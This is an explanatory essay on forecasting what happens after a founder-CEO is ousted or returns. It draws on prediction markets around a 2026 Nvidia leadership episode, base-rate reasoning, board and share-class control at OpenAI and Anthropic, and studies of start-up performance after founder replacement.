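# Forecasting what happens to a company after its founder-CEO is removed or returns

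## Founder removals and returns as events to forecast

Boards sometimes push out a founder-CEO, a chief executive who founded or co-founded the company, and some of these founders return days or years later. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, a co-founder, as CEO. Two days later it chose Emmett Shear as interim CEO, but on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return.

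Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, give one record of what people expected between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement. The price of a contract works as a rough probability. Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* opened on the day of the resignation, and early prices put a return by 30 November at 5.8%, by the end of December at 10.8% and by the end of 2027 at 31%. On the last evening before the reinstatement, traders in a separate Polymarket contract on Nvidia's next chief executive put Huang's chances at roughly 11%, according to *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Traders on the rival site Kalshi put them at about 16% the next morning, just before the news. Traders had not expected the resignation either. Three days before it, they thought Huang was likely to keep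 the job, as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported.

A single return cannot show whether 11% was a bad forecast, although Grigera Naón more or less calls it a failure. If a forecaster's 11% forecasts are sound, about one in nine of those events will happen. Judging the forecast requires knowing what usually happens in similar cases, and that depends on which cases count as similar.

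### Four events under one name

A founder can leave or return to the CEO job in four ways, and each needs its own forecast. In an ouster with a permanent successor, the board or investors force the founder out, perhaps by pressing for a resignation, and someone else takes the job permanently. In a voluntary handover, the founder decides to leave the job. A founder who returns after years is a boomerang CEO, meaning a former chief executive whom the board reappoints after a permanent successor has held the job. In a rapid reinstatement, a removed chief executive returns within about a month, before any permanent successor has taken over.

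Some real cases, such as Huang's exit, fall between ouster and voluntary handover. Jones said that Huang had resigned voluntarily, while Tangermann (2026), in *“Diva Down:” Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, described mounting pressure on the board to fire him. Both accounts can be true. Nvidia made the resignation effective immediately, named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, and then began looking for a permanent one. Founders who plan a handover seldom leave this way, so "ouster" is the better label, although the public statements don't establish what the directors told Huang.

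The same episode was nearly an ouster with a successor instead of a rapid reinstatement. Pringle (2026) noted in *Nvidia stock teeters again* that Nvidia had reportedly approached Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, within days of the resignation. If Haas had signed that week, the removal would have been recorded as an ouster with a permanent successor, and any later comeback by Huang would have counted as a boomerang return.

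Two invented cases show the limits of these definitions. Suppose the board had refused to reinstate Huang until February 2027, with Kress still interim CEO. Huang would have been away too long for a rapid reinstatement, but he wouldn't have been a boomerang CEO because nobody had held the job permanently in his absence. An accurate count would list this case separately. In the second case, a founder hands the job to a deputy, stays on as chair and takes it back three years later. This meets the definition of a return after years, but the founder chose to leave and kept a board seat throughout, so returning was much easier than it would be for a founder the directors had removed.

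These distinctions change the probabilities a good deal, so forecasters who agree can still give very different numbers if they are answering different questions. Traders gave a 31% chance of a return by the end of 2027, but about 20 points of that were for a return during 2027, too late for a rapid reinstatement. The chance of a return within a month was between the 5.8% for November and the 10.8% for the end of December.

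### Past cases and present details

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one in question. The base rate is the share of cases in that class in which a given outcome occurred. If a forecaster finds 40 founders who lost their jobs under pressure, and 4 of them were back within a month, the base rate of rapid reinstatement in that class is 10%. (The figures are made up.)

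Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky called forecasting from the specifics of a case an "internal approach" and treating the case as one of many an "external approach". Later writers prefer "inside view" and "outside view". People rely heavily on the inside view even when the specifics are scanty and unreliable, and more heavily still when they know the case well or feel involved in it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, found that managers do the same in business decisions, tending to treat each problem as unique and to neglect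 the statistics of the past.

A forecaster taking an inside view of Nvidia had plenty to consider, including a suspected spy, a chair who had refused in public, and a letter from two investment firms, one of them holding about $1.9 billion of the shares, asking the board to keep Huang's return possible. Each of these details comes with a story about why it should matter, which a base rate lacks. *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1977) reports that people generally ignore base rates unless they can read them as causes, which helps to explain why "one in ten came back" is so much less persuasive than "the shareholders are in revolt".

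Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the widest class gives the most reliable figures but may be too mixed to be informative about the case at hand, while the narrowest gives the most natural comparison but has too few cases. For Nvidia, "all founder-CEOs who left under pressure" is a wide class. "Founders of very large technology companies who left over a personal scandal, with an interim in charge and big shareholders asking for them back" fits far better but might include only a handful of people. In a class of four, a different outcome in one case changes the base rate by 25 percentage points.

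The worst reference class is usually a single case. The head of a major film studio told McKinsey Quarterly, for *Taking the ‘outside view’*, that a typical revenue forecast used only one earlier film. The equivalent for founders is to reason from Steve Jobs at Apple, or from Sam Altman at OpenAI, to whoever is in the news. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested the alternative. In a study of private-equity investment decisions, forming a reference class of analogies worked better than relying on a few that the decision maker already knew. In a second study, of film revenues, similarity-based forecasting, which combines a reference class with reasoning from individual cases, produced better forecasts than regression models. The details of a case can therefore help forecasters decide which past cases count as similar, before they look at how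 those cases ended.

Neither study was about chief executives, and the wider evidence is good but not overwhelming. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes tournaments in which training in probabilistic reasoning, including base rates and reference classes, improved accuracy by around 10%. Training in scenario thinking improved it by about as much, so the benefit was not unique to base rates. Still, the best individual forecasters tended to ask for the base rate before looking at the particulars.

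Forecasts of quantities, such as revenue growth or the share of staff who leave, need the same discipline. Kahneman and Tversky's rule is to pull an intuitive estimate towards the class average, and to pull harder the less predictable the outcome is. Their example is an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The editor believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives a predictability score of 0.6, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect foresight. The corrected forecast keeps only that fraction of the distance from the average:

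4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

An editor who was right 55% of the time would score 0.1 and should forecast 4,800. Anyone who claims to know how a particular company will do without its founder could usefully ask which of these two editors they are more like.

### Updating in odds form

Once there is a starting probability, new evidence should move it by a definite amount. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

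new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not.

Early on, Polymarket priced a return by the end of December at 10.8%, which is odds of 0.108 / 0.892, or about 0.12. Jones then said that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Suppose, for illustration, that boards about to give way issue a flat refusal like this 40% of the time, and boards that hold firm do so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the odds fall to about 0.06 and the probability to 5.7%. The refusal is evidence against a return, but it is far from conclusive, because a board that is losing an argument also has reasons to sound firm.

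The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a price change how strong traders thought a piece of evidence was. On the night of 22 November President Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement, and by early the next morning Huang's price in the contract on the next chief executive had risen from roughly 11% to roughly 19%. His odds therefore rose from 0.12 to 0.23. If the statement was the main news of the night, traders treated it as about twice as likely if Huang was going to get the job as if he was not. That ratio looks low for an intervention by the head of the government whose security concerns stood in the way, but the outcome is now known, and hindsight makes outcomes look more predictable than they were. Kahneman and Tversky list this error among the reasons experts overrate their own foresight.

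Kahneman and Tversky distinguish base-rate data from a Bayesian prior (the probability held before the latest evidence arrives). A market price can serve as a prior, but it already reflects the details of the case, so multiplying those details in again counts them twice. Pieces of evidence can also overlap. The investors' letter and the petition for Huang's return belonged to one campaign, so a forecaster should apply one joint ratio to both rather than a full ratio to each. Finally, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, since zero times any ratio is zero. On 15 November the analyst Dan Ives wrote that he saw "no chance" of Huang's return as chief executive. Eight days later, he said that the board had "no choice but to bring him back" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

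### Selection effects and abnormal returns

If companies that replaced their founders grew faster afterwards than companies that kept them, the difference could be a selection effect, meaning that it arose because the companies that replace or recall founders already differed from the rest. Boards often act after a bad year, and Kahneman and Tversky note that firms picked for a poor year will on average do relatively better in the next one, because part of any extreme result is luck. Some recovery would therefore have come even if the founder had stayed. People are bad at recognizing selection effects. Tversky and Kahneman asked 68 people about a man who might install a burglar alarm and might be burgled within the same period. Of these, 56 said that a burglary made an alarm more likely and that an alarm made a burglary less likely. The two answers contradict each other, since a statistical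 association between two events has the same direction whichever event is given first. The respondents had thought of the alarm as protection and forgotten that it is also a sign that something may have gone wrong. A founder's removal is also such a sign, so estimates that correct for selection deserve more weight than raw before-and-after comparisons.

An abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that the movement of the wider market does not explain. The simplest version subtracts the market's change from the share's. At midday on 23 November Nvidia was up roughly 34% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was up 5%, so Nvidia's abnormal return was about 29 percentage points. More careful versions first allow for how strongly the share usually responds to the market. The measure works well when the company is small and the news concerns it alone. Nvidia was large,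 and by Nolan's account its jump set off the rally in the index, so subtracting the index's rise removes some of the effect being measured. An abnormal return also captures only the surprise. If investors had already put the chance of Huang's return at 19%, the jump reflects only 81% of what they thought he was worth to them. It also measures shareholders' expectations on a single day. Later profits may disappoint them, and a share price reveals very little about staff or safety.

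### What to watch afterwards

Four outcomes matter after a leadership shock, meaning the sudden removal, resignation or reinstatement of the person who runs a company. Performance is the easiest to observe, through revenue, profit and the share price, or through funding rounds if the company is private. But a successor's effect on performance takes several quarters to show in the accounts. Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion five days after Huang left, but that quarter had ended on 25 October, when Huang was still in charge.

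Resignations, where people go and whether the company can replace them are better evidence of the effect on staff than threats or petitions. Nearly 9,000 of the almost 180,000 signatures on the "Stand with Jensen" petition reportedly came from current employees. Although that is a fair measure of loyalty, it doesn't reliably show how many would have quit.

A company's strategy shows in its products, acquisitions and large spending commitments. To tell whether the strategy has changed, a forecaster needs a record of the company's plans from before the founder left or returned. On the day of the resignation, Jones said he expected Nvidia's product roadmap "to continue without interruption", which is a prediction forecasters can test.

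Safety posture is the hardest of the four. It means what outsiders can observe of an AI lab's commitments, spending and actions to limit harm from its models, where an AI lab is a company that develops advanced AI models. Outsiders can compare successive versions of a published safety policy, track who runs the safety teams and whether they stay, and check whether test results appear before or after a model's release. Spending is harder to see, because labs choose what to disclose. Nvidia's reinstatement announcement is an example of the evidence forecasters have to work with, though it concerned export controls and national security rather than AI models. It described a new committee of independent directors and a search for a first chief compliance officer. Forecasters can check in a year whether the post has been filled, but they can't tell from the announcement whether the officer will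 be able to stop a sale that the chief executive wants.

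## How often founders are removed and who has the power to do it

Published estimates of how often founders are replaced or leave range from 15% to more than half, mostly because researchers counted different things. Ewens and Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied venture-backed companies, which are young companies that investment firms fund in exchange for shares. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, recorded who was running such companies at their initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public, and how long those people stayed. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, gives a rough figure for founders who leave before an IPO. Noam Wasserman, known for his work on founder succession, gave a rate for chief executives in a 2008 article, *The Founder's Dilemma*.

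| Source | Companies | Event counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewens and Marx | 11,929 venture-backed companies founded 1995–2008 | The company replaced at least one founder, in any role | 15% |
| Knowledge at Wharton | Not stated | A founder left before the IPO, for any reason | About 40% |
| Wasserman | 212 US start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s | The founder was no longer CEO when the company was three years old | 50% |
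| Aran and colleagues | 158 venture-backed US companies with one class of voting shares, IPOs 2002–2020 | Someone other than a founder was CEO at the IPO | 58% |

Ewens and Marx's rate is low partly because their sample includes the many companies that failed early. They cite earlier research in which 75% of more than 22,000 venture-funded start-ups ended up worth nothing, and a company that folds in its second year may never replace a founder. Their count also covers founders in every role, so the rate for founder-CEOs alone can't be higher than 15% in their sample. The companies in Aran and colleagues' study had all survived long enough to go public, so their investors had years to replace the chief executive.

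Almost 40% of the replaced founders in Ewens and Marx's data appear to have stayed at the company in another role. A count of departures, like the Wharton figure, excludes these founders but includes those who left voluntarily. All four rates describe start-ups, most or all of them with outside investors. According to earlier research cited in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs*, venture-financed companies replace their founders at markedly higher rates than companies where outside investors have little control. These rates would therefore be a poor guide to a family firm.

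None of these rates separates ousters from other departures. For chief executives in general, exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* estimates that about three in ten departures between 2017 and 2025 were forced, though the share was 18.7% in 2017 and 36.8% in 2018. Similarly, in Aran and colleagues' data, press releases or news coverage mentioned poor performance in about a third of "standalone" exits. These are exits in which the board replaced the CEO or the CEO resigned, not ones in which the job ended because someone bought the company or it closed.

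A forecaster can turn this into a rough starting rate for a founder who runs a listed, venture-backed company. Among companies whose insiders held extra votes, where 89% of the CEOs were founders, standalone exits ran at 7.0% a year. If a third of them were forced, the yearly risk of an ouster is about 2.3%. Over five years, at a constant risk, that comes to

1 − (1 − 0.023)^5 ≈ 11%

The share of departures that were forced is the weakest part of this estimate. Companies often disguise a dismissal as a retirement. Aran and colleagues also searched coverage for reports of poor results, so their search would miss a founder who left over a scandal or a quarrel with the board.

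### Success as a risk factor

In young companies, the risk that a founder-CEO will be replaced can rise as the company does well. Wasserman (2003), in *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, began with field research and then analysed the succession histories of 202 internet companies to estimate how the chance of replacement changed as other events occurred. Finishing the product and raising a new round of money from outside investors both increased that chance dramatically.

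Until the product exists, a company's hardest problems are usually technical, and the founder often understands them better than anyone else. Afterwards the company needs to sell the product, support its customers and manage a growing payroll, and the board may prefer a chief executive who has done that before. The founder also gives up some of the power to choose the chief executive in each funding round, since new investors usually ask for shares, board seats and contractual rights in return for their money. Fast-growing companies tend to raise money often, so their founders tend to give up this power repeatedly. Ewens and Marx similarly point out that investors may replace a founder whose company is struggling, but also one whose company is growing quickly if they doubt that the founder can manage it at a larger size.

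A good year is weak evidence that a founder is safe, and removal is more likely in the months after a product launch or funding round than in an average month. How much more likely is uncertain outside the internet industry of that period. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) found, across several industries, that founder-CEOs were more likely to keep their jobs when the top management team had more specialized technical knowledge.

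Success also gives a founder more bargaining power. When many investors want to invest in a company, its founder can refuse terms that a founder with fewer interested investors would have to accept. Whether a funding round makes an ouster more likely therefore depends on what the founder gave up in it.

### Control rights, step by step

Control rights are the votes, board seats and contract terms that decide who can remove the chief executive. In a US company the board of directors appoints and dismisses the CEO, normally by majority vote, so a forecast should start with who the directors are and who chose each of them. Suppose the founders of a start-up fill two of its three board seats and an investor fills the third. The next funding round adds two seats, one for a new investor and one for an independent director whom both sides accept. The founders and the investors now have two votes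 each, so the independent director decides whether the founder-CEO keeps the job.

Shareholders usually elect the directors, which is why classes of shares matter. In a single-class company every share has one vote. In a dual-class company the founders and other insiders hold shares with more votes, often ten each. A founder with 15% of the shares, all of them carrying ten votes, has

(15 × 10) / (15 × 10 + 85 × 1) = 64%

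of the votes if nobody else holds the high-vote kind. Directors who dismissed this founder could expect to lose their own seats. Unequal voting rights have become common: Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found them at about 35% of companies that went public in the US in 2025, up from about 10% in 2000.

Investors' contracts may also give them a veto over issuing shares, borrowing heavily or selling the company. An investor with a veto can block a plan the chief executive needs and use that leverage to ask for a resignation, though the veto doesn't include the power to dismiss anyone. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), earlier versions of the corporate charter of Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models, required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred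 shareholders, who were mostly outside investors. A confidential agreement listed the decisions.

When a nonprofit controls a company, its directors decide who runs the company, and they commonly choose their own successors too. Investors can't vote the directors out, but they can still withhold money, and employees can still leave.

### Whether extra votes protect a founder

Chief executives leave without a takeover about as often at dual-class companies as at single-class ones, although many people on both sides of the argument over dual-class shares assume that such shares make a founder almost impossible to remove. Aran and colleagues followed 79 dual-class companies and 158 single-class companies of similar size, industry and IPO date until July 2025. Chief executives left without a takeover at 38% of the dual-class companies and 39% of the others. Those at dual-class companies lasted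 longer overall, with a median of 5.6 years after the IPO against 4.4, because takeovers ended far more tenures at single-class companies.

Poor results put CEOs at about the same risk in dual-class and single-class companies. Aran and colleagues estimate that 66% of CEO exits at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones would not have happened if the company had done well, and the difference could easily be due to chance. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft. After its 2019 IPO, its two co-founders held about 48% of all votes through shares that carried 20 votes each. An investors' association warned that they would govern "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". Four years after the IPO, co-founder Logan Green gave up the CEO job to an outsider, David Risher.

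Only 11 of the 79 dual-class founder-CEOs held a majority of the votes when their company went public. On average they held 25.6%, less than the 37% that venture investors held between them, and CEOs left more often where those investors had more votes. The study is therefore good evidence that a large minority of the votes offers little protection, but 11 cases can't show much about a founder like Mark Zuckerberg, who controls more than half the votes at Meta. A majority holder may still step down under pressure, since staying can damage the company in which most of their wealth is invested. Such a resignation is different from a board removing the founder against their will, and it should usually take longer.

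Votes seem to matter more when a CEO has few of them. In an earlier draft with a smaller comparison group, Aran and colleagues reported that CEOs with less than 5% of the votes faced a 21.4% chance of turnover each year, against 9.2% for those with more. Above 10%, additional votes made little difference. These are associations, and a selection effect could explain part of them, because founders who can negotiate extra votes may be the ones investors think the company most needs to keep. Matching companies on size and industry doesn't correct for that.

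Being a founder may in itself give a CEO some protection. *Founder involvement in CEO turnover* (Kowalewski, Majda-Kariozen and Socha, 2023) examined 484 CEO turnovers from 2000 to 2015 and found that boards were less likely to fire a poorly performing founder-CEO than a poorly performing outsider. Other chief executives were also less likely to be fired when a founder sat on the executive or supervisory board.

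This is hard to reconcile with Aran and colleagues' results. Founders ran 89% of their dual-class companies and only 42% of the single-class ones. Strong founder protection should therefore have given the dual-class companies clearly fewer standalone exits, even if the extra votes had no effect, but it didn't. Their sample is the closer match for a US technology company, and a forecaster starting from it should make only a small reduction for founder status.

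### Who could remove Anthropic's chief executive

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a structure that fits none of the usual types. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, two bodies share the power to choose directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share carries a right to profits.

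The founders' share gives them far more power than their ownership would. Figures from the filing, reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They can sell or give away those shares, and the company can issue new ones, without reducing the 50.1%. The founders' control ends only after their joint company has had fewer than three of them left in it for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave.

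No founder controls this vote alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, would need at least three of the other six founders to side with him. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

Even if the founders were united, they couldn't use their 50.1% to stop a chief executive's dismissal, because the board normally makes that decision. The trust can't dismiss a chief executive directly either. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they exert influence through the directors they choose. The trust chooses four directors and the founders' share elects three, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If all seven seats are full, the trust's four directors can therefore remove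 Amodei even if all three directors elected by the founders object.

When Anthropic filed, however, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the other three included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. A vote that split the two groups would have tied, and loops reports that the charter in force before the IPO let the chief executive break ties. If that rule survived the IPO and covers a vote on the chief executive's own job, Amodei could have broken the tie to keep his job.

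The trust may not be able to fill the empty seat alone. One of its four directors has "designated" status. When the trust names this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust therefore securely controls three seats, the founders have three, and employees could decide who gets the seventh if an appointment is disputed. This fits Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But employees can vote only on appointments to that seat and removals from it. They have no vote on the chief executive, and they can't stop four sitting directors who have already made up their minds.

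An ouster at Anthropic is legally possible but would be easy to reverse. The founders would still elect three directors, so if the board removed Amodei by four votes to three, he would need only one of those four directors to change sides. The appointment to the trust's empty seat is worth watching because it could decide whether there is a majority for removal.

### OpenAI in 2023 and since its reorganization

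OpenAI's board had more freedom to remove its chief executive in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, its directors chose their own successors, and neither investors nor employees had a vote, so no shareholder or founder could lawfully overrule the majority of directors who dismissed Sam Altman. Yet he was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors before his return. Control rights determine who can dismiss a chief executive, but whether the dismissal lasts also depends on people whose cooperation the company needs, and a count of votes and board seats leaves them out.

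In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic has the same legal form. OpenAI's nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint all of the corporation's directors and to replace them at any time. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive. The reorganization gave Altman nothing like the Anthropic founders' 50.1%. On paper, he is easier to remove than Anthropic's chief executive, because the Foundation's directors can replace an entire board that refuses to act, while Anthropic's trust can replace only the directors it elects.

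## How companies perform after a founder is replaced

In most raw comparisons, companies that replaced a founder did worse afterwards than companies that kept theirs. The best evidence on venture-backed start-ups nevertheless suggests that replacing the founder helped. Both can be true, because the observed gap between the two groups has two parts:

observed gap = causal effect + selection effect

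The causal effect of replacing a founder is the difference between how the companies that did so performed and how they would have performed with the founder still in charge. The selection effect is the difference between how they would have performed with the founder and how the companies that kept their founders performed. Researchers can't observe how the companies that replaced a founder would otherwise have performed, so they have to estimate it.

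Replacing a founder can look harmful even when it helps, as this invented example shows. Suppose a struggling start-up has a 10% chance of reaching an IPO or a good sale if the founder stays in charge, and a healthy one has a 40% chance. Replacing the founder raises those chances to 15% and 45%. Among 1,000 start-ups, boards replace 200 founders, mostly at struggling companies.

| | Struggling | Healthy | Reached an IPO or good sale |
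|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the founder | 160 | 40 | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| Kept the founder | 320 | 480 | 224 of 800 (28%) |

The companies that replaced their founders did 7 points worse. If they had kept them, only 32 of the 200, or 16%, would have succeeded. The causal effect is therefore 21 − 16 = 5 points, the selection effect is 16 − 28 = −12 points, and

−7 = 5 + (−12)

Selection can also make replacing a founder look more beneficial than it is. If investors mainly replaced founders whose companies were outgrowing them, those companies would tend to do well afterwards whoever was in charge.

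A board deciding whether to replace its founder needs to know the causal effect of doing so. A forecaster who knows only that a board has just replaced its founder should use the observed rate, 21% in the example, because the company was probably already struggling. If the forecaster also knows that the company was healthy, the right figure is 45%.

### Venture-backed start-ups

Ewens and Marx found in their raw data that start-ups that replaced a founder were less likely to reach an IPO or an attractive acquisition. They had good reasons to suspect selection, because investors may replace a founder when a start-up is in trouble, a founder who sees poor prospects may choose to leave, and a struggling company may find it hard to recruit a strong executive.

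Ewens and Marx therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that changes whether a company replaces its founder but affects the company's success in no other way. They used changes that 14 states made to the law on non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a rival for a time after leaving. Stricter enforcement makes it harder for executives to move to a start-up, so investors have fewer candidates to replace a founder. As expected, companies replaced founders less often where enforcement became stricter and more often where it became looser.

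In its simplest form, the calculation divides one change by another:

causal effect = change in the success rate / change in the replacement rate

Suppose, again with invented figures, that looser enforcement raised the share of companies replacing a founder from 15% to 20%, and the share reaching an IPO or good sale from 20% to 22%. If the law affected success only through replacements, the 5 extra replacements per 100 companies led to the 2 extra successes. Each extra replacement therefore raised the chance of success by an average of 2 / 5, or 40 percentage points.

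When Ewens and Marx used the law changes in this way, their result reversed, and replacing a founder appeared to help. Their *Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”* reports estimates for 8,879 start-ups, without controls for permanent differences between states. The chance of an IPO or attractive acquisition after a replacement was 6.3 percentage points lower in the ordinary comparison but 42 points higher in the instrumented estimate. The company's value when investors sold their shares was about 25% lower after a replacement in the ordinary comparison, but more than five times as high in the instrumented estimate.

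These sizes are very uncertain, though the direction of the result deserves much more confidence. The 95% confidence interval around the 42-point estimate runs from about 11 to 73 points. When Ewens and Marx allowed for differences between the investment firms behind the companies, the estimate rose to 90 points, which is too large to be a typical effect. The law changes also predicted replacements less strongly in that version, and instrumented estimates become unreliable when that link is weak.

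The estimate applies to companies whose decision to replace the founder depended on whether they could hire a suitable executive. It doesn't cover companies whose board would have dismissed the founder whoever was available, perhaps over a scandal, or whose founder had enough votes to refuse.

The estimate would be wrong if non-compete law also affected success other than through founder replacement. It easily could, because looser enforcement also helps start-ups hire engineers and sales staff. In the invented example, if easier hiring of these staff accounted for one of the two extra successes, the effect of a replacement would fall from 40 points to 20. The estimate would also be wrong if states changed their laws because of how their start-ups were doing.

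Ewens and Marx found no clear link between the law changes and either employment growth in a sample of 625 start-ups or the number of IPOs and acquisitions in a state. But the estimate for IPOs and acquisitions was imprecise. In the states that changed their laws, the data were consistent with anything from a 37% fall to a 13% rise after stricter enforcement. If stricter enforcement reduced successful sales for reasons unrelated to founders, the method would exaggerate the benefit of replacing them.

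Replacement appeared to help more when the founder then left the company altogether. It also mattered more when the founder had held one of the top executive jobs. One possible reason is that a new chief executive can change a company more easily once the previous one has left. But the founders who left had more experience before the start-up than those who stayed (about 16 years compared with 14.5), and fewer of them had a PhD (12% compared with 19%). Companies may have kept the founders whose technical knowledge they still needed, and pushing those founders out could do harm.

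Investors disagree about whether to replace founders at all. Ben Horowitz called his investment firm's preference for founders who will stay on as chief executive the "most controversial component of our investment strategy". In *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup CEO Replacement and Performance*, Conti and Graham examined whether the prominence of a start-up's investors matters. They studied 3,695 US start-ups, about 30% of which changed chief executive between 2008 and 2015. They counted an investor as prominent if it ranked in the top 5% for its ties to other well-connected investors.

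To reduce selection bias, Conti and Graham used coarsened exact matching, which groups broadly similar companies and compares them only within each group. Prominent investors made a replacement more likely, and companies that replaced the chief executive had better financial results and more innovation afterwards. The gains were larger when the new chief executive came from outside, and larger still when that person had already run an investor-backed start-up.

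Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, as Conti and Graham acknowledge. Prominent investors may be better at spotting companies that are about to succeed. They may also provide advice and introductions to customers, which would help a company even if its chief executive stayed. The sample includes chief executives who weren't founders, and it leaves out companies that had dropped out of the database by 2015. The title of Conti and Graham's summary, *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs*, is stronger than this design justifies. But their results are consistent with Ewens and Marx's finding that start-ups can benefit when investors bring in an experienced executive.

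### Small companies without venture investors

Ordinary small companies that replace their founder fail more often, but those that survive grow faster. Jing Chen and Peter Thompson's *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* followed 4,172 Danish start-ups, each created by a single founder in 1999 or 2000. Almost none had venture capital, and only 18% were high-tech. Chen and Thompson counted a replacement only if the founder stopped running the company but still controlled its ownership, so the founders they counted had mostly handed over the job voluntarily rather than been ousted.

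Of the companies that replaced their founder by 2002, 35% survived to 2004, compared with 74% of those that kept theirs. Among the survivors, average sales in 2004 were 55% higher at the companies that had replaced the founder, although the two groups had started with similar sales.

The survival gap comes partly from how Chen and Thompson built the sample. They included companies that kept their founder only if those companies survived to 2002, but they included companies that replaced their founder even if those closed or changed owners before then, as 126 of the 374 did. Of the 248 still going in 2002, 132 (53%) lasted to 2004. Counting only those 248 narrows the gap from 38 points to 21. Some founders may also have left because the company was already closing. In addition, a sale to a new owner counts here as not surviving, while Ewens and Marx would count a good sale as a success.

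Early failures even decide which group looks better overall. If companies that didn't survive count as having no sales, average sales per company in 2004, in thousands of Danish kroner, were roughly:

- kept the founder: 0.738 × 4,929 = 3,640
- replaced the founder, including early failures: 0.353 × 7,639 = 2,700
- replaced the founder, excluding early failures: 0.532 × 7,639 = 4,070

Companies that replaced the founder were 26% behind with early failures included and 12% ahead without them. The first figure counts companies that were already closing as failures caused by the replacement, while the second omits any early failures the replacement did cause. The fairest figure is probably between the two.

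The survivors' faster growth could also have arisen without better managers, because if changing managers drives weak companies out of business, the remaining companies will be stronger on average. The growth also depended on how the company had started. Among survivors in the middle half by first-year sales, companies that replaced their founder went on to have sales about 60% higher than those that didn't, but there was no difference in the top quarter. A forecaster therefore shouldn't expect a company with a strong start to grow faster after replacing its founder.

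### When a founder dies

Studying deaths helps avoid selection bias because boards don't choose which founders die. *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) used US government records to find roughly 25,000 start-ups where a founding team member aged 60 or younger died within five years of the company's opening. It matched each start-up with another of the same age, industry, state and legal form, and with a founding team of similar size and age. The two groups had followed similar paths before the death.

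Afterwards, companies that had lost someone had about 16% lower employment, 35% lower revenue and 22% lower revenue per worker than their twins. The damage lasted at least ten years. These companies were also about 12 percentage points more likely to close within a year, which implies a rise from roughly 8% to 20%. Closures account for much of the lost revenue, because a closed company is counted as having none. Among companies that stayed open, revenue fell by about 10% and employment by about 5%.

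These figures cover the whole founding team, which Choi and colleagues define to include everyone who joined in the first year. Losing a founder did about twice as much damage as losing an early employee. A later version of the study, *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023), found that a founder's death still reduced a company's chance of survival more than an early employee's did, but that the two had similar effects on the size of surviving companies. The records don't identify the founders of corporations, so the researchers counted the three best-paid people among those present in the first three months as founders. Some of these people will have been well-paid employees, and many founders will not have been chief executives. Losing a founder-CEO could therefore do more harm than these averages suggest.

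The companies were also small, averaging about 15 employees at the time of the death, and came from almost every industry. The damage was worse where the founding team was small and where the company sold mainly to other businesses, whose managers may have dealt with one particular person. Choi and colleagues also cite Norwegian research by Becker and Hvide, who found large and lasting harm to survival, employment, revenue and profits after founders died.

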